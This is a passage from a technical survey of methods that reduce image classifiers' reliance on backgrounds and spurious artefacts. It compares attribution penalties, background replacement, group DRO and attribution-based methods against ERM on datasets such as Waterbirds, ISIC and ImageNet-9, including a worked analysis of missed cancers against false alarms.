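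| The penalised attribution is low, but another remains high | Training has fitted one attribution method | Use LIME and altered backgrounds |
| Accuracy improves as much with arbitrary masks | General regularisation | Repeat training with arbitrary masks |
| The network handles new backgrounds but fails on images from a new source | An unmasked artefact or a nuisance inside the object | Edit each suspected cue separately |
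| Errors are concentrated on small or off-centre objects | Reliance on size or position, or too little detail | Move and resize objects on a fixed background |

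## The effect on accuracy compared with ERM

Making a classifier rely less on backgrounds sometimes lowers its clean accuracy, but in several experiments it stayed the same or rose. Theory predicts both outcomes, depending mainly on how informative the background is and how much training data there is.

### Training loss, overfitting and useful backgrounds

ERM by definition finds the lowest possible training loss $L$, so minimising $L + \lambda A$ instead, where $A$ is the background attribution, can match that loss but not go below it. In practice, training rarely reaches either minimum, so a penalised network may still end up with the lower training loss. The penalty may also reduce test loss, because ERM fits chance patterns in the training sample, some of which are in the background.

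Linear regression shows how large this effect can be. Suppose we have 100 training images, each with one object pixel and 49 background pixels, all independent and normally distributed, and the label contains noise of variance 1. If the background is unrelated to the label, least squares on all 50 pixels has an expected squared error of 0.50 in training and 2.02 on new images. Ignoring the background about doubles the training error, to 0.99, but halves the error on new images, to 1.01.

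Suppose the background explains an amount $v$ of the label's variance that the object does not. Ignoring the background then adds $v$ to the noise. With 100 training images, ignoring it still gives the lower test error as long as $v$ is below 1. With 1,000 images, $v$ must be below about 0.05, because there is enough data to estimate the background weights well. So a mask is most likely to improve clean accuracy when data is scarce and the background adds little information about the label. When the background is informative and stable, clean accuracy should fall, as it did from 98.7% to 92.7% in the earlier two-feature example.

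### Removing a redundant feature can still hurt

Khani and Liang (2021) show in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the feature adds no information. They study noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features. The label is $y = \theta^\star\!\cdot z$, where $z$ holds the core features, and the spurious feature $s = \beta^\star\!\cdot z$ is also a function of them. Many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest norm.

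Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover. Without $s$, the error in the fitted weights is $(I-\Pi)\theta^\star$, so the model knows nothing about the directions it has not seen. If the model can use $s$ and gives it weight $w$, the error becomes

$$(I-\Pi)(\theta^\star - w\beta^\star), \qquad w = \frac{\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\,\theta^\star}{1+\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\,\beta^\star}.$$

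The training data determines $w$, which the model also applies in the unseen directions. This raises accuracy on test groups where $s$ relates to the label there as it does in the training data, and lowers it on groups where the relation is reversed.

For example, let $\theta^\star = (1,1,1)$ and $\beta^\star = (1,1,-1)$, with the single training example $z = (1,0,0)$. Without $s$, the weights are $(1,0,0)$. With $s$, the model splits the weight equally between $z_1$ and $s$, giving weights of $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ on the core features. On a group with $z = (0,1,0)$, removing $s$ raises the squared error from 0.25 to 1. On a group with $z = (0,0,1)$, it lowers the error from 2.25 to 1. If the first group makes up more than 62.5% of the test set, removing $s$ raises the average error.

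Khani and Liang also show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with each value of that feature, and that it can make a model more dependent on other spurious features. They report similar effects in nonlinear models trained on face photographs and online comments. The exact formula applies only to the linear case, and a background is rarely a function of the object. Still, these results mean that a fall in accuracy does not prove that the background held information the object lacked.

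### How a constraint can reduce the data needed

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) gives the more favourable result. An explanation constraint rules out some models, and the smaller set that remains has less capacity to fit noise. The paper measures this capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. With high probability, the trained model's test loss exceeds that of the best model in the set by at most the sum of a sampling error and a term proportional to this complexity.

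A mask in a linear model is a simple case. Let the weights have length at most $B$ and the background weights length at most $\tau$. With $n$ training images, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{B\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x_{\text{core}}\|^2}+\tau\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x_{\text{background}}\|^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose $B=1$ and the core region accounts for 25 of the image's average squared length of 100. The complexity is at most $10/\sqrt n$ without a constraint and at most $5/\sqrt n$ with $\tau = 0$, so a quarter as many images give the same bound. With $\tau = 0.1$, it takes about 34% as many.

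The saving depends on two conditions. First, the best of the models that satisfy the constraint must still be good, which fails if the label depends on the background. Second, the constraint must hold on new images. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the constraint carries over to new images, but a neural network can satisfy it on the training images and violate it elsewhere. The result compares upper bounds, which need not be close to the actual errors. In practice the saving can be far larger, as it was for the toy images of Ross and colleagues.

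### Differences from ERM in the experiments

The table gives the difference between each method's score and that of the ERM network in the same paper, in percentage points except for RCS. Clean accuracy on ISIC is the mean of the group accuracies. Decoy MNIST, plant leaves and Waterbirds are missing because their test images have altered or rebalanced backgrounds, so they do not measure clean accuracy.

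| Study and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, Salient ImageNet-1M | Background noise | −0.6 | Core accuracy +7.2 |
| | Saliency regularisation | +0.7 | Core accuracy +2.4 |
| | Both | +0.6 | Core accuracy +11.8 |
| Heo and colleagues, Salient ImageNet subset | Gradient penalty | −8.1 | Accuracy under background noise −5.3, RCS +0.05 |
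| | PGD | −2.6 | Accuracy under background noise +2.7, RCS +0.11 |
| | PGD and gradient penalty | −1.8 | Accuracy under background noise +6.3, RCS +0.17 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, Salient ImageNet subset | Gradient penalty | −3.6 | RCS +0.03 |
| | R4, adversarial | 0.0 | RCS +0.20 |
| Heo and colleagues, ISIC | Gradient penalty | −0.9 | Worst group +4.3 |
| | PGD | +1.4 | Worst group +8.5 |
| | PGD and gradient penalty | +2.3 | Worst group +11.6 |
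| Ghitu and colleagues, ISIC | Gradient penalty | −9.5 | Worst group +11.3 |
| | R4, sampled | +5.3 | Worst group +26.5 |
| | R4, certified | +3.4 | Worst group +19.9 |
| Dreyer and colleagues, hand X-rays | Latent penalty, VGG-16 | 0.0 | Brightened images +27.9 |
| Dreyer and colleagues, skin photographs | Latent penalty, EfficientNet-B0 | −5.5 | Images with hidden message +12.7 |
| Elisha and colleagues, ImageNet | Concept-guided, ViT-B | +1.1 | ImageNet-A +8.0 |

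Larger gains in robustness do not come with larger losses in clean accuracy. Among the methods of Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty lost the most clean accuracy on the Salient ImageNet subset, dropping from 96.4% to 88.3%, and gained the least robustness. The drop amounts to about 12 of the roughly 150 test images. Its standard error is about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

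### Why the cost varies

**Type and strength of penalty.** The input-gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy in all four comparisons where Heo and colleagues or Ghitu and colleagues used it alone. On ISIC, Ghitu and colleagues found that the gap between the gradient's certified limits in the patch region was more than 200 times smaller with the penalty than with ERM, and the same happened in the rest of the image. They conclude that the network learned poorly from any region, which may explain the lower accuracy. The certified version of R4 did not shrink the gap in either region, and its accuracy was higher than ERM's.

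Losses computed on images with perturbed backgrounds still require the network to classify the object, which limits this kind of drop in accuracy. A weak penalty also lowers accuracy only slightly, but it may bring little benefit, as with the saliency regularisation of Singla and colleagues.

On ISIC, where Heo and colleagues trained from scratch, ERM averaged 77.3%, which left plenty of room for improvement. On the Salient ImageNet subset, where they started from a pretrained network, ERM reached 96.4%. That network was probably trained on the test images, since the subset comes from ImageNet. If so, part of ERM's score comes from memorising those images, and a method that changes the network more would lose more of that benefit.

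None of these studies varied network size alone while measuring both clean accuracy and robustness, so the effect of size is unknown. Architecture does matter, and for some networks Rao and colleagues found settings that improved both the attributions and the classification. The clearest case was an X-DNN, a version of ResNet-50 whose integrated gradients take little compute. Its F1 score rose by 1.4 points, and the share of attribution inside the bounding boxes rose by 7.2 points.

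These results came from the best of many checkpoints and three penalty strengths. Overall, there was a trade-off between attribution and F1. Rao and colleagues explain this trade-off by the similarity between their training and test photographs. The context that helps in training also helps in the test, so discouraging its use makes the task harder.

Heo and colleagues chose the learning rate, optimiser and initialisation that suited ERM best and mostly reused them for the other methods, which favours ERM. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength based on the loss on validation images with changed tags, which favours robustness over performance on ordinary images. Elisha and colleagues used learning rates of at most $5\times10^{-6}$, so fine-tuning could change the network only slowly. They compared the result with the network before fine-tuning, so extra training of any kind might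 account for some of the 1.1-point gain.

ERM can also be a misleading baseline. On the knee X-rays of Zhang and colleagues, a VGG-16 with the gradient penalty had a lower error with the original tags (0.275 grades) than a network trained on X-rays without tags (0.490), but only because it still used the tags. The training is meant to remove accuracy gained this way. Comparison with a baseline trained without the artefact, where one is available, separates this intended loss from damage to the network's ability to recognise the object.

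### Who pays on ISIC

An average can also hide a loss for one group. The table gives the accuracies that Heo and colleagues report for the three ISIC groups, with standard deviations over three runs. The last column is the average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the dataset, assuming that half of the benign images have a patch.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | All images |
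|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 76.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 11.3 | 81.0 |
| CDEP | 72.1 ± 5.4 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 62.2 ± 4.7 | 83.0 |
| Average noise | 62.3 ± 11.7 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 16.7 | 79.1 |
| PGD | 65.4 ± 5.4 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.7 ± 6.7 | 81.1 |
| Intervals | 68.4 ± 3.4 | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 4.8 | 81.8 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 69.6 ± 2.8 | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 4.1 | 82.7 |
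| Intervals and gradient penalty | 66.6 ± 3.1 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 4.7 | 81.6 |
| Always answering "benign" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 89.5 |

All seven methods were more accurate than ERM on benign lesions but missed more cancers. With the gradient penalty, sensitivity on malignant lesions fell by 16.4 points, although the unweighted average fell by only 0.9 and accuracy over all images rose by 4.4. Overall accuracy is particularly misleading here, since a program that calls every lesion benign would have higher overall accuracy than every network in the table. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show the drop in sensitivity either, because ERM's worst group was benign lesions without patches.

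A network that stops using the patches should shift in this direction. No malignant image has a patch, so a network trained with ERM treats the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. Images without patches contain about 4.2 benign lesions for each malignant one, compared with 8.5 in the whole dataset. If benign lesions look the same in images with and without patches, a network that ignores patches will give a patch-free lesion about half the odds of being malignant that a network using patches would. At the same decision threshold, it will raise fewer false alarms on these images and miss more cancers.

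Accuracy on benign lesions with patches went up, although a network that ignores the patches should raise more false alarms on these lesions. Heo and colleagues suggest that they are easier to classify because they appear at a smaller scale. A test with the patches painted over gives some support to this. The network trained with intervals and a gradient penalty still classified 82.5% of these lesions correctly (standard deviation 9.5), compared with 66.6% of benign lesions that never had a patch. But it had classified 99.6% correctly with the patches visible, so it had not stopped using them entirely.

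### What a different threshold could explain

A developer can trade missed cancers for false alarms without retraining, by changing the score above which the network classifies a lesion as malignant. Heo and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds, but their group accuracies allow an estimate if the scores of malignant lesions and of benign lesions without patches are assumed to be normally distributed with equal spread. Raising ERM's threshold until it classifies 67.1% of these benign lesions correctly, as the gradient penalty did, would lower its sensitivity from 79.6% to about 70%.

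On this estimate, the threshold accounts for about 9 of the 16 points that the gradient penalty lost. The other 7 would mean that the network had become worse at telling the lesions apart, but sensitivity varied so much between runs that they could be due to chance. Without the distributions assumed for this estimate, we can be certain only that ERM could keep a sensitivity of at least 59% at that level of false alarms, by changing a random quarter of its "malignant" answers to "benign".

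PGD with a gradient penalty compares better with ERM. If ERM's threshold were set to match this method's 69.6% accuracy on benign lesions without patches, ERM would have a sensitivity of about 68%, slightly below the method's 70.4%. So most of the difference between the two networks could come from the threshold.

The same calculation weakens the evidence that training reduced reliance on the patches. Heo and colleagues infer this reduction from a smaller gap between accuracy on malignant lesions and accuracy on benign lesions without patches. Changing ERM's decision threshold could also close that gap, at about 69% accuracy on both groups. This would raise ERM's worst-group accuracy by 13 points without changing which features the network uses.

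### Consequences for a screening tool

Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how common cancer is and how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 lesions without patches, of which 1% are malignant. Going by the group accuracies, each network would produce these errors:

| Training | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20 | 4,366 |
| Gradient penalty | 37 | 3,257 |
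| PGD and gradient penalty | 30 | 3,010 |

The gradient penalty avoids about 68 false alarms for each additional missed cancer, and the combined method about 147. None of these networks is good enough for a clinic, but a developer would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers with better ones. To compare networks fairly, the developer should set each one's threshold to reach the same required sensitivity, then count false alarms on benign lesions without patches, since patched lesions make any network that uses patches look more specific than it is.

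This comparison still leaves out the main reason to train against patches, which is that one may appear beside a cancer. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches next to malignant lesions, an ERM network's sensitivity fell by 69.5 percentage points. If the ERM network here lost as much and the combined method lost nothing, the combined method would catch more cancers overall once more than about 13% of them had patches beside them, even at the original thresholds. Assuming that the combined method would lose nothing is optimistic, and Heo and colleagues did not test it.

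## Removing or replacing the background instead

Comparing a method with ERM shows whether it helps, but not whether using the same masks another way would help more. A developer with masks can also delete the background, paste the object onto a different background, or remove the object and keep the background. Other methods need no masks, but rely on group labels, a balanced sample or the trained network's attributions.

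### Blank pixels are unusual too

The simplest edit uses a mask to paint the background grey or black. A network trained only on such images has no training on real backgrounds, so the developer also has to blank backgrounds at deployment, which requires a mask for every new image. Blanking them only at deployment causes the opposite mismatch, because the ordinary photographs used for training rarely contain large blank areas.

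Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that blank areas mislead classifiers. A ResNet becomes more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword" when scattered squares of 16 × 16 pixels are blanked. Blanking squares at random lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blanking the most important squares first, because the important squares lie together and look less like a maze when blanked. A drop in accuracy on blanked images therefore does not prove that the network needed the missing pixels.

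The outline of the blank area can also reveal the class, for example when the hole is shaped like a cow. A generative model can fill the hole, but it may paint back the part that was removed, such as a dog's snout. Training on blanked images makes networks more tolerant of the grey, but Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that it does not stop them from using the outline. Their method, layer masking, removes the masked region again at every layer and fills its edge with averages of the neighbouring values. A ResNet-50 using this method stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the squares in each image missing.

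### Segmenting the object before classifying it

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested deletion in use without any extra training:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects.
2. For each object, the program paints everything else grey, crops the image to the object and classifies it with CLIP.
3. The program picks one of the objects and returns its label.

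The last step, picking which object to classify, is the difficult one. For their main results, Rubinstein and colleagues picked the object for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. The correct label isn't known in practice, and this rule can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that guessed at random between two classes on each of four objects would get at least one right 94% of the time, and the rule would pick that object. Rubinstein and colleagues present the rule as a way to test the segmentation, not as a practical method. They also tried a usable rule, which picks the object that several CLIP models classify with the most certainty.

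| Input to CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, worst group | ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | ImageNet-D, background subset | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% | 87.2% |
| Object picked by certainty | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| Object picked using the true label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% | 100.0% |

With the usable rule, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 falls below what the classifier gets from the whole image. Most of the large gain on ImageNet-D remains. Rubinstein and colleagues did not compare their method with an attribution penalty, so these results don't show which works better.

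Deleting the background can also help explain a classifier's errors. On CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds, CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with uncommon backgrounds. Greying out the backgrounds still left a gap of 8.5 points, even when the true label was used to help choose which object to keep, so more than half of the original gap probably has another cause, such as animals that are harder to recognise.

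Using the segmentation model itself as the classifier does not avoid the problem. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), SAM 3 had a worst-group accuracy of 38.0% on Waterbirds.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

If the developer replaces backgrounds during training, the finished classifier needs no masks. In the two-pixel model, suppose every training image gets a random background pixel, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The expected squared error is then

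$$(1-w_1)^2 + w_2^2,$$

which has its only minimum at $(1, 0)$. Unlike added noise, a complete replacement leaves nothing of the original background for the network to recover, however many pixels it has. The new backgrounds should come from all classes. With two classes, a background that always comes from the other class would indicate the wrong label, and a network could learn to use that too.

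Roder and Schweighofer automate the replacement in a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. People mark the object on a coarse grid in a few hundred images, and a small network learns to mark it in the others.
2. A generative model fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
3. During training, the program resizes, shifts and rotates an object, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

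Waterbirds required 287 marked images. Masks that left some background attached to the bird did little harm, but masks that cut off parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply. This agrees with the corrupted-mask experiments of Ghitu and colleagues. The quality of the filling mattered less, since using the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

Waterbirds favours AutoBackSwap because its test images, like the ones the method creates for training, are birds pasted onto backgrounds. Spawrious is a fairer test because a text-to-image model generated each of its dog pictures as a whole scene. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by about 10 to 38 points on five of the six versions of Spawrious and left it almost unchanged on the sixth.

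### Counterfactual images and a direct comparison with a penalty

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use each mask to make two new images. With $\hat x$ for the filling, these are

$$x_{\text{F}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\hat x, \qquad x_{\text{CF}} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot\hat x.$$

The "factual" image $x_{\text{F}}$ has the same object on a new background, so it keeps its label. The "counterfactual" image $x_{\text{CF}}$ has the same background without the object, so its label becomes "not $y$". With $p_y$ for the probability of class $y$, the loss for each image is

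$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f(x_{\text{F}}),y\big)-\log\big(1-p_y(x_{\text{CF}})\big).$$

On ImageNet-9, they removed a rectangle around the object, because a hole in the object's own shape would have revealed the class.

For an image of a field with the cow removed, the last term is 2.30 if the network gives "cow" a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if it gives 10%. But when there are only two classes, lowering the probability of "waterbird" raises the probability of "landbird". The term then trains the network to treat empty water as evidence of a landbird, which could reverse its reliance on the background instead of removing it. Training the network to give the classes equal probabilities would avoid this, but Chang and colleagues found that it worked poorly.

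They compared training on these images with training under an input-gradient penalty on the correct class's logit, using the same masks or boxes. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and AUC in percent for camera traps at new locations. On ImageNet-9, the altered images have a background from the next class in the list. The factual row gives results for the best filling on each dataset.

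| Training | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, altered | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, reversed background | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 | 47.5 ± 0.6 | 98.4 | 76.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 ± 1.4 | 98.4 | 77.6 ± 0.9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 |
| Factual images | 83.5 | 53.3 ± 0.7 | 98.4 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| Counterfactual images, inpainted | 80.5 | 50.0 ± 0.4 | 95.2 | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
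| Factual and counterfactual | 81.2 | 54.2 ± 1.0 | 94.8 | 89.6 ± 0.7 | 72.3 ± 2.1 |
| Both, with the penalty | 81.9 | 55.5 ± 2.1 | 94.8 | 90.6 ± 0.0 | 73.2 ± 1.1 |

Editing the images clearly beat the penalty on the altered versions of ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. On camera traps, the penalty beat every edit used alone, but it led the best one by only 0.3 points. Combining the two approaches helped most on this dataset. Filling the animal's box with tiles of background scored 70.4 alone and 74.0 with the penalty, the highest result there.

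The comparison on ImageNet-9 is somewhat unfair to the penalty, because its reported strength was $10^{-4}$, the lowest value Chang and colleagues tried. However, raising the strength to 100 moved attributions towards the object but lowered accuracy on the altered images to 45.9%, below that of ERM.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of filling. On reversed Waterbirds backgrounds, it was 80.7% when random noise replaced the background and 69.3% when a one-step adversarial attack perturbed it. Neither edit is reliable with an arbitrary filling, so a developer should expect lower accuracy than the best reported results.

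Some methods improved accuracy without greatly reducing reliance on the background. When Chang and colleagues gave an object the next class's background, the probability the ERM model assigned to that class rose by 10.1 points. The rise was 9.9 points with the gradient penalty, 9.2 with shuffled background pixels, 7.4 with inpainted counterfactuals and 6.8 with all three. Shuffling gave the largest accuracy gain of any single method on ImageNet-9, including on unaltered images, but much of that gain may have come from the extra training images of each object.

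### Group labels and balanced samples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs a group label for each training image, such as "waterbird on land". It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big),$$

where $D_g$ here contains the training images in group $g$. It also needs strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has no loss left to reduce in any group.

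Last-layer retraining takes a network trained with ERM and retrains only its last layer, using a small sample with equal numbers from each group. It relies on the finding that ERM networks often learn to recognise the object even when their last layer gives too much weight to the background.

Both methods need images that break the correlation. If the background matches the label in every training image, two of the four groups in the two-pixel model are empty. A classifier that uses only the background has zero loss on the other two, so group DRO does not penalise it. Heo and colleagues recommend using masks instead of group labels in such cases, which they expect in medical imaging. The ISIC data is an example, because none of its malignant lesions have patches beside them.

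### Using the trained network's own attributions

MaskTune, by Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), needs neither masks nor group labels. It uses a network trained with ERM to compute a heatmap for each training image, and blanks the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the image's mean. It then trains the network for one more epoch on the blanked images, so that it has to rely on other parts of the image. The weakness is that the blanked pixels may belong to the object.

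Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, found that this is a real concern. On Waterbirds, their ERM network's heatmaps scored the bird more highly than the background on average. Their own method therefore allows for both possibilities:

1. Blank each image from the least to the most highlighted pixels, and stop where the loss starts to rise sharply. The remaining region contains the evidence the network uses most.
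2. Assume that this region is the object, and paste it onto the rest of an image from another class. Alternatively, assume that it is the background and swap the roles.
3. Retrain the last layer on the original and combined images.
4. Keep whichever assumption gives the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images.

The final step requires group labels for the validation images, but not for the training images.

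The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. "No exceptions" means the training set contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A dash means the paper gives no separate result.

| Method | Roder and Schweighofer, all groups | Roder and Schweighofer, no exceptions | Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 33.4 ± 4.4 | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 80.8 ± 1.3 |
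| Group DRO | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 27.6 ± 3.8 | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 89.3 ± 3.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 ± 0.8 | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 92.3 ± 0.2 | – |
| Chang and colleagues' images | 85.7 ± 2.3 | 79.1 ± 3.2 | – | – |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7 | 92.2 | – | – |
| Decompose-and-Compose | – | – | 92.3 ± 0.4 | – |
| MaskTune | – | – | – | 86.4 ± 1.9 |

When the data contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of class and background, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ERM, while the two methods that use masks still worked. When there were some exceptions, retraining the last layer on a balanced sample came close to AutoBackSwap. Results for group DRO differ between papers, perhaps partly because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy, which ignores groups, to decide when to stop training.

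Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed images with extra birds and corrected mislabelled species, which made the task easier for ERM. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues list the same MaskTune score and spread beside their ERM result of 70.8%, which suggests a gain of 15.6 points. Comparing the two methods on the corrected data gives a more credible gain of 5.6 points.

On MetaShift, another set of photographs, Decompose-and-Compose reached 78.3% worst-group accuracy, against 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 61.3% for ERM. On Dominoes, which joins a photograph to a spurious handwritten digit, the heatmaps did favour the digit, as MaskTune assumes, but MaskTune scored 65.8%, below ERM's 72.8%.

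### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what information the developer has and whether the training set contains exceptions to the correlation.

| Available information | What the evidence favours | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Masks in training only | Replace backgrounds, then test whether an attribution penalty adds anything. For a small artefact such as a skin patch, PGD with a gradient penalty or R4 has more direct evidence. | The best filling varies between datasets, and some fillings do worse than ERM. |
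| Masks also in use | Train on replaced backgrounds first. Delete backgrounds in use only if the segmentation model reliably finds the right object. | Picking objects by certainty lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9. |
| Group labels for the training images | Use group DRO, or retrain the last layer on a balanced subset. | Neither works if the exceptions are missing from the training data. |
| A small balanced sample | Retrain the last layer on it, or use it as the validation set for Decompose-and-Compose. | Both keep the earlier layers, so the network must already have learned to recognise the object. |
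| None of these | Mark the object in a few hundred images and use AutoBackSwap. If that is impossible, try MaskTune. | MaskTune's gain on corrected Waterbirds was modest, and it did worse than ERM on Dominoes. |
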